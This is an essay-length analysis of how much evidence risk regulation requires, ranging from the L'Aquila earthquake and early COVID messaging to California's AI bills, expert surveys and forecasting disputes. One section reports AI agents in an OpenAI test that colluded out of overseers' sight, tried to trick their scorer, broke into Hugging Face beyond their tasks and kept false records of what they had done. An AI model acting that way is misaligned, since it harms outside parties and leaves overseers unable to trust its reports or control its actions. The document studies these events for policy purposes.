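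Officials therefore had options between ordering an evacuation and telling residents to relax. Etienne and Palermo argue in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (2012) that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks because they faced few consequences if they were wrong. Prosecuting them changes that, but it may also make experts say nothing. After the charges, Boschi said he no longer gave journalists his opinion. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal court's criminal verdict was appropriate, but warned seismologists not to treat it as a vindication, because they are also responsible for how they communicate a correct analysis.

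### Reassurance at the start of COVID-19

Eleven years later, the same fear of panic affected what leaders told people about a pandemic. In February 2020 President Donald Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even severe flu, while publicly predicting that it would disappear. In March he told Woodward that he had played it down to avoid a panic. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later gave a similar reason for doing so. On 3 March Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, said cheerfully that he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital where he thought there were coronavirus patients. On the same day, behavioural scientists advising his government recommended telling people not to shake hands.

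Britain also had a more careful argument for waiting. On 9 March Chris Whitty, the chief medical adviser, warned that if restrictions began too early, people would tire of them and find them hard to sustain, an idea that became known as "behavioural fatigue". If people will obey strict rules for only so many weeks, a government should save those weeks for when they prevent the most infections. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on how soon people tire and how much the epidemic grows in the meantime. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter that month asking the government to publish its evidence on how soon people tire.

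In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged these decisions "too little, too late", called February 2020 a lost month, and found that the idea of behavioural fatigue had no basis in behavioural science. However, Petherick and colleagues (2021), who followed 14 countries through most of 2020, found that people gradually kept less distance from others, though they wore masks more. A decline over months is still a weak reason to wait when infections are doubling within days.

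The lockdown began on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded from modelling that starting it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48 per cent of those in the first wave. That is roughly what one would expect if infections doubled once during the week, because starting the same measures one doubling earlier halves the infections and deaths that follow. The Inquiry added that a lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if milder restrictions had come sooner.

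The estimate has a wide margin of error because it relies on modelling an earlier lockdown that never happened. Researchers at Imperial College London, who had published almost the same central figure in 2021, gave a range equivalent to about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. The estimate also covers only the first wave, and some people it counts as saved might have died in a later one. It leaves out the harm that an earlier lockdown would have done. The statistician Simon Wood has argued, from the timing of deaths, that infections were probably falling before 23 March because people had already changed their behaviour. If so, bringing the legal order forward might have achieved much less than the Inquiry thought.

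Wood's objection to the lockdown estimate is serious, but it doesn't support the case for reassurance. If people's own caution brought infections down, then telling them about the danger earlier would probably have saved lives even without a lockdown order.

### When an appeal for calm is informative

Someone at L'Aquila could have called for calm in a way that helped. They could have said that tremors like these seldom lead to a large earthquake, perhaps one time in fifty, but that the risk was well above normal and nobody could tell which night would be dangerous. They could then have advised anyone in an old masonry building to go outside after a strong shock. This message need not have frightened people more than the tremors already had, and the experiments on fear suggest that the practical advice would have made them more likely to act on the warning.

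The advice also lets listeners see whether the speaker is using a call for calm to postpone protection. If a health minister asks people not to panic about a new virus but tells them how to avoid infection and when the next figures are due, the call for calm postpones protection very little. A minister who only reassures people leaves them without guidance if the reassurance is wrong.

It also matters whether the speaker would have said something else if the evidence had been worse. Bertolaso arranged the reassurance before the experts met, so the people of L'Aquila would probably have heard it whatever the experts thought. Vittorini took it for a finding about the earthquake risk, but it was evidence only that officials wanted the town to be calm.

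## How much evidence AI regulation should require

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters involving the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for safety, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. As Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

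No AI model had caused a disaster of this kind, and both sides knew it. They disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a technology to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet.

### The case for a high standard

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to Newsom against the bill. They complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

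Newsom did not go that far, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he objected that a threshold based on size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to analyze how the leading models' abilities and risks were developing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions.

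Newsom had at least said what evidence he wanted and found people to produce it. This didn't prove he would act on the results, since the tobacco companies had also promised research, but other people could hold him to what he had said.

In the same month, seventeen scholars, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and including Li, published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because major laws based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. Their priorities, which Stanford RegLab also published, included better knowledge of the risks and more transparency about how companies design and develop AI.

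They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted the resemblance to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain protections if a model can do certain things. The idea is useful because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But somebody has to watch for the condition, and it has to appear early enough for the response to work.

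The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to wait until they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a would-be poisoner can get the same information from any search engine, restricting a chatbot prevents very little. This comparison is sensible for a model that already exists, but making it for next year's model requires a forecast, and Casado objected that the discussion was still based on "research questions and hypotheticals".

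The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the forecasts themselves. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and available at AI as Normal Technology, they ask how anyone could justify a figure such as a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI. An insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no similar cases to count. Nobody can work out from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it. Astronomers can partly calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which is guesswork even when expressed as a number.

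Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion partly on political grounds. Because a law against publishing models for anyone to download would burden many people, they think a government needs a justification for it that those people could reasonably accept. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

The objection to numerical risk estimates is sound, but it applies equally to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is negligible, and a government could just as well ask which policies would be adequate if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference comes from their view that the state must justify restricting people's freedom. Someone who thinks the state's first duty is to protect its citizens could agree that the risk is unknown and still put the burden of proof on the companies.

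*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in September 2026, still argued for a high standard and held up the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, and the first test went ahead three years later. This is a good example of investigating an alarming idea instead of dismissing it or giving in to it, but the people building the bomb did the work themselves, before the explosion, and had the physics they needed. An AI company that followed their example would have to show, before building a model, that the model could not cause a catastrophe, which is more than SB 1047 required.

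### Why the available evidence may mislead

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues, all AI researchers, responded to the demand for evidence. They accept that policy should use evidence, but argue that a government relying only on the evidence it already has will overlook certain risks, because that evidence depends on who produces it and what is easy to study.

Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Companies also do much of the AI research. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, researchers emphasised performance far more than ethics or users' rights.

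Even a disinterested researcher will find some harms easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate the group with subtler stereotypes. Some tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflect how capable it is. Because AI researchers come mainly from a few countries, they may neglect problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India.

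Casper and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a good safety record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. But there was already evidence of the danger, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and some of them argued against the launch. A record of near misses would have been more informative than a record of safe landings, provided managers paid attention to it.

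These biases can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Benefits can be hard to measure, and researchers who fear a catastrophe also choose which experiments to run. Skewed evidence is therefore a good reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper and colleagues think calls for more evidence about AI resemble those that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three such statements with the topics removed and ask the reader to guess who made each one, which is hard to do. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from Lofgren's letter, and one is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action.

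But similar wording is weak evidence of similar intentions. The committee member who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976 might have said something similar. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people who ask for evidence by isolated quotations or treating them as a single group.

The evidence on smoking in 1965 also differed from the evidence on AI in 2024. By 1965 the first solid evidence on smoking was fifteen years old, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. Someone who asked for more proof was dismissing existing measurements. When Lofgren said in 2024 that there was little evidence of mass casualties from AI, she was right about observed harm.

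Ozone depletion and climate change are closer parallels. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway, who recall that scientists predicted both kinds of damage before they could detect it, and that the predictions led them to look for it. Requiring observed harm before regulating would have been a poor rule in both cases. But those predictions came from chemistry and physics that other scientists could check in a laboratory, and forecasts about advanced AI have no equally solid basis.

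### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules that make companies reveal what they know. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with tobacco.

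They list fifteen objectives for such rules.

| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Give the government its own expertise | National institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Make developers record what they know | Registration of advanced systems; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
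| Let others check the records | Full access for officials and edited versions for the public; courts able to compare one company's records with another's |
| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a national institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare companies' records in this way.

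Compulsory records matter because companies may otherwise avoid keeping any. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an email, since an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. If the law requires a written risk assessment, keeping quiet is no longer the safer choice. The public waited about forty years for the tobacco industry's internal papers. Requiring written assessments is meant to produce comparable records while they can still affect a decision.

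One objection is that fifteen duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already publicly promised to meet some of the most demanding ones, such as assessing risks. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if legislators found it persuasive, which is how evidence should influence law. That is mostly right, although legislators can also pass a bad law in response to a dramatic but unrepresentative incident.

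They are too quick, however, to treat the low cost of process rules as settling the matter. Take the chance of danger *p*, the loss *L* and the cost *C* from the earlier sum about waiting, and let *e* be the share of the loss that a rule would prevent. The rule is worth having if

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose the loss *L* is 1,000. A ban that costs 60 and prevents 90 per cent of the loss is worthwhile if the probability *p* is above 6.7 per cent. A reporting duty that costs 1 and prevents 5 per cent of the loss, because officials sometimes notice trouble in time, is worthwhile if *p* is above 2 per cent. But if officials seldom read the reports and the duty prevents only 1 per cent of the loss, *p* has to be above 10 per cent, so the duty needs stronger evidence than the ban even though it costs much less. These invented numbers illustrate why a process rule needs a plan for using the information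 it produces.

The scholars who had asked for a high standard of evidence moved in the same direction. In Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, Bommasani said that governments could speed up the production of evidence and so avoid being "paralyzed" by the lack of it. In July 2025 he and nineteen others, including Narayanan, recommended in the journal *Science* that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They also remained wary of rules triggered only by a model's cost or computing power. Casper and colleagues accept such rules when the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

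The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Process rules help when testing and incident reports can supply the missing evidence. They help much less with a danger that would give no sign until it was too late.

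### From SB 1047 to SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study Newsom had asked for, appeared in June 2025. It counts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence, alongside observed harm. This standard is much easier to meet than Lofgren's. A company can test whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack without waiting for anyone to carry one out.

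That September Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation.

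Both laws only partly follow the evidence-seeking approach. They cover incident reports and plans to reduce risks, two of the most important items on Casper and colleagues' list. Neither requires the independent audits that SB 1047 would have introduced, though Illinois will require them from 2028. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but companies write these frameworks themselves.

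Newsom had objected to SB 1047's size threshold, yet SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The main difference is that SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. With hindsight, California could have passed the reporting duties in 2024 and argued about the ban separately. Because the veto blocked both, the state got its reporting duties about a year later than it might have.

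### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research to investigate.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of their assigned problems were impossible to solve, and agents working on these looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal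 answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the rest.

The agents also tried to hide their cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, all of them small-scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

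The inquiry also illustrates the problem Casper and colleagues described, because OpenAI controlled the evidence. It limited the scope to the period around the attack, had the investigators on its premises for six days in total and could remove confidential information from their report. The inquiry didn't cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. Evidence that depends on a company's invitation can also be skewed even when everyone involved behaves well. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, praised OpenAI's openness and stood by their findings, but they wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

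The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents included one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

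Congressman Suhas Subramanyam thought the incident was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Federal law doesn't require reports, and California's SB 53 requires only some. It counts loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, though lawyers could argue about whether these agents qualified. A law that requires reports only after someone is hurt will leave out many of the near misses that would be most useful for judging a catastrophic risk.

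### Two readings of the same facts

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that there might not be another warning before it was too late. "More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about such figures applies to it.

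*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, gives a sceptical reading. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a huge amount of computing power, confined them in a poorly secured environment and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The essay compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find out what will fail.

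Most of this is compatible with METR's findings. It explains how the agents came to behave this way, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless. If training rewards undetected cheating, more capable agents may learn to cheat better, whether or not they have anything like a will. The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers choose places for test flights where a crash will hurt few bystanders, while this test damaged another company's security.

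The essay accepts that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI, and warns that an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. But it doubts that AI would cause human extinction. It also calls misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, an incoherent idea, because critics describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to cheat. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, since people do disagree about whose intentions should count. It matters less in the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke their instructions and harmed a company that had no part in the test.

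Narayanan and Kapoor's reading falls between these two. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they write that known precautions would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They also admit that their earlier work paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.

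### What has changed since 2024

The people who asked for more evidence in 2024 have not all stayed where they were.

| Who | Position in 2024 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 and asked for an empirical analysis | Signed SB 53 in 2025 |
| Bommasani and co-authors | Wanted strong evidence before highly committal policy | Wanted governments to require disclosure and encourage testing (2025) |
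| Narayanan and Kapoor | Thought estimates of extinction risk too unreliable for policy | Think the same of the estimates, but want companies to be liable for their agents and urgent investment in controlling them (2026) |

Only the last of these changes followed the break-in, so the incident cannot explain the other two. Newsom and the scholars had moved towards rules that produce evidence, which require less proof of danger beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about hacking and careless companies in response to new facts about both. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept that governments invest far too little in protection against catastrophic cyberattacks and pandemics, but they still consider warnings of extinction wrong, though sincere.

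That is a reasonable way to respond to evidence. The break-in weakens the 2024 argument that the risks were merely hypothetical, because the warnings included agents that defeat their confinement and attack an outside company. It doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, since as far as anyone knows it harmed no ordinary people. Lofgren's standard remains unmet because no AI model has caused mass casualties, and taken literally, the standard can't be met by anything less.

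Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible while agents are still far from able to do serious harm and are bad at hiding their tracks. They count the break-in as evidence for this view, but it supports them only partly. The Indian Express reports that the agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realised, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice if the agents had not attacked another company. A case of serious harm that no smaller incident had preceded would count heavily against the prediction. Compulsory reporting of near misses would help to test it sooner.

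Some people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction now want more than reports. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, yet supports developing independent expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems. An approval requirement is a substantive rule and in that respect goes further than SB 53.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent verification of AI companies' safety work. Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI has backed this provision, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators employee-level access. He also asks what companies must do once evaluators find a problem. By early December 2026, three major proposals for regulating advanced AI were before Congress, and none had become law. All three would let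 the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials using it to block a model would have to decide for themselves how much evidence of danger is enough.

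## Whose interests count in the dispute over AI warnings

Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, and people learned to distrust an industry that plays down harm. By contrast, some of the AI companies that new laws would regulate are warning of the danger themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

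This is a problem for any test that looks for an industry denying harm. One of Lamb and Mattila's six questions is whether a policy would hurt the speaker's material interests. An observer who asks this about Anthropic might trust the company because it wants rules that would cost it money, or suspect that the rules would cost its rivals more. Breakthrough Journal describes some people who take the developers' fear as a sign of real danger and others who think the leading companies want a slowdown because the race has become too expensive. Other AI companies and investors oppose regulation, as industries usually do, so a listener can't predict which side someone will take just from knowing that they make money from AI.

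### The charge against the companies

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Regulation can work this way. A mandatory two-million-dollar audit would barely affect a developer with billions in revenue, but a start-up with three million may have to close.

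Others say that warnings about AI advertise it, because software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls Amodei's position a "commercially useful version of AI Doomerism" that can help hype a share offering reportedly worth two trillion dollars. Yet it grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere, as does Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Customers can download open-weight models and run them without paying either company, and Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best of these were only about four months behind.

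People can partly check the charge of regulatory capture by reading the laws a company supports. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves most of its duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to drive out start-ups. Support for a ban on open-weight models would be much stronger evidence of capture, because a ban would protect the big companies' prices even if it made nobody safer.

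The danger from AI could be real even if AI companies would profit from the rules. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer even though DuPont, their largest maker, could expect to sell the substitutes when it came out in support of international limits in 1986.

The media scholar Dave Karpf makes a stronger argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), because his doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks Amodei believes his own warnings but is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei's plan includes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that AI companies' employees have, much as government supervisors work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them to eventually apply for jobs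 at the company. He compares the plan to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf's prediction about evaluators' careers is a guess, and Amodei wants outside evaluation to become compulsory. But a company that helps to write its own rules can favour the ones it already follows, even if its chief executive is honest. Karpf therefore wants the government to enforce tougher rules and hold companies liable for harm. Sacks also points to Anthropic's commercial interest but wants fewer rules, so agreeing that the interest exists doesn't settle which of them is right.

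### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He is not a neutral judge, since he helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

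For the first claim he relies mainly on a survey of 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. He writes that over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both figures match the survey's results, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports in more detail. The exact share for the first figure was 51 per cent, from 1,489 answers to three versions of the question.

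But the survey doesn't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran it think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at such venues. Only about 10 per cent of those invited in December 2024 replied. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the true share would be lower. Self-selection can have a very large effect, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates. Before a Harvard event, the median audience member put the risk at 40 to 60 per cent, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey had put it at 5 per cent.

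*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance in that earlier survey ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, which asked AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and the share was about the same in universities and in industry. This supports Alexander's comparison between insiders and outsiders, though it also suggests that few in either group put extinction first.

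The researchers in the 2024 survey also disagreed widely with one another. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. When asked what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed.

Alexander adds examples of people who gave up money or a job to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Their sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, although sincere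 people can still be mistaken. Paul Christiano, who is also on Alexander's list, is harder to call independent. He left OpenAI in 2021 but was on its board by November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The second claim is better supported, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He therefore can't have invented the fear to sell Anthropic's shares. This doesn't answer Karpf, who already accepts that the fear is genuine.

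Alexander's third claim is plausible because frightening the public is a risky way to win customers. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He adds that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking publicly about extinction, which would be odd if they were using the fear of extinction as marketing. These points are evidence against a plot to create fear, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that a company knows regulation is coming and is trying to shape it.

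### The charge against the critics

People who warn about AI have made a similar accusation against their opponents. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston studied the attacks on AI safety groups that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston is on one side of the dispute too, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies.

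Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", or criticising METR. Each became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund. Johnston also names the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

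Those findings show who posted, what and when. Johnston goes further when he calls the backlash a "concerted messaging campaign", because that requires evidence that people planned it together. The timing is weak evidence of that, since Coxon's posts had 173 million views and people who disagreed with him would have replied that week anyway. The sample also can't show what share of all scepticism about AI danger comes from the industry, because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash. He reports that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few critics were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

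Johnston acknowledges that the people giving warnings also have money behind them. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and some of them to spend the money on AI safety politics. OpenAI has links to both sides, since its president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future. Someone who judged the dispute by the participants' financial ties would have to distrust nearly everyone in it.

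### Disagreement among forecasters

Some people disagree just as strongly without any obvious financial reason. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

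The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement. News reports such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* sometimes give only the experts' figure.

The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read each other's arguments, talked and looked for questions that might change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

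*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the report on the project, found that the groups differed more about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs than about what to expect in the next few years. Neither those expectations nor misunderstanding explained most of the gap. The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or a severe decline in human wellbeing in the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. The project had 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common sincere disagreement is. But it does show that people can listen to each other for two months, with little to gain from stalling, and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred in their forecasts for the shorter period.

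Some experts may also disagree because they have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to learn them.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. An AI reached that level in July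 2025.

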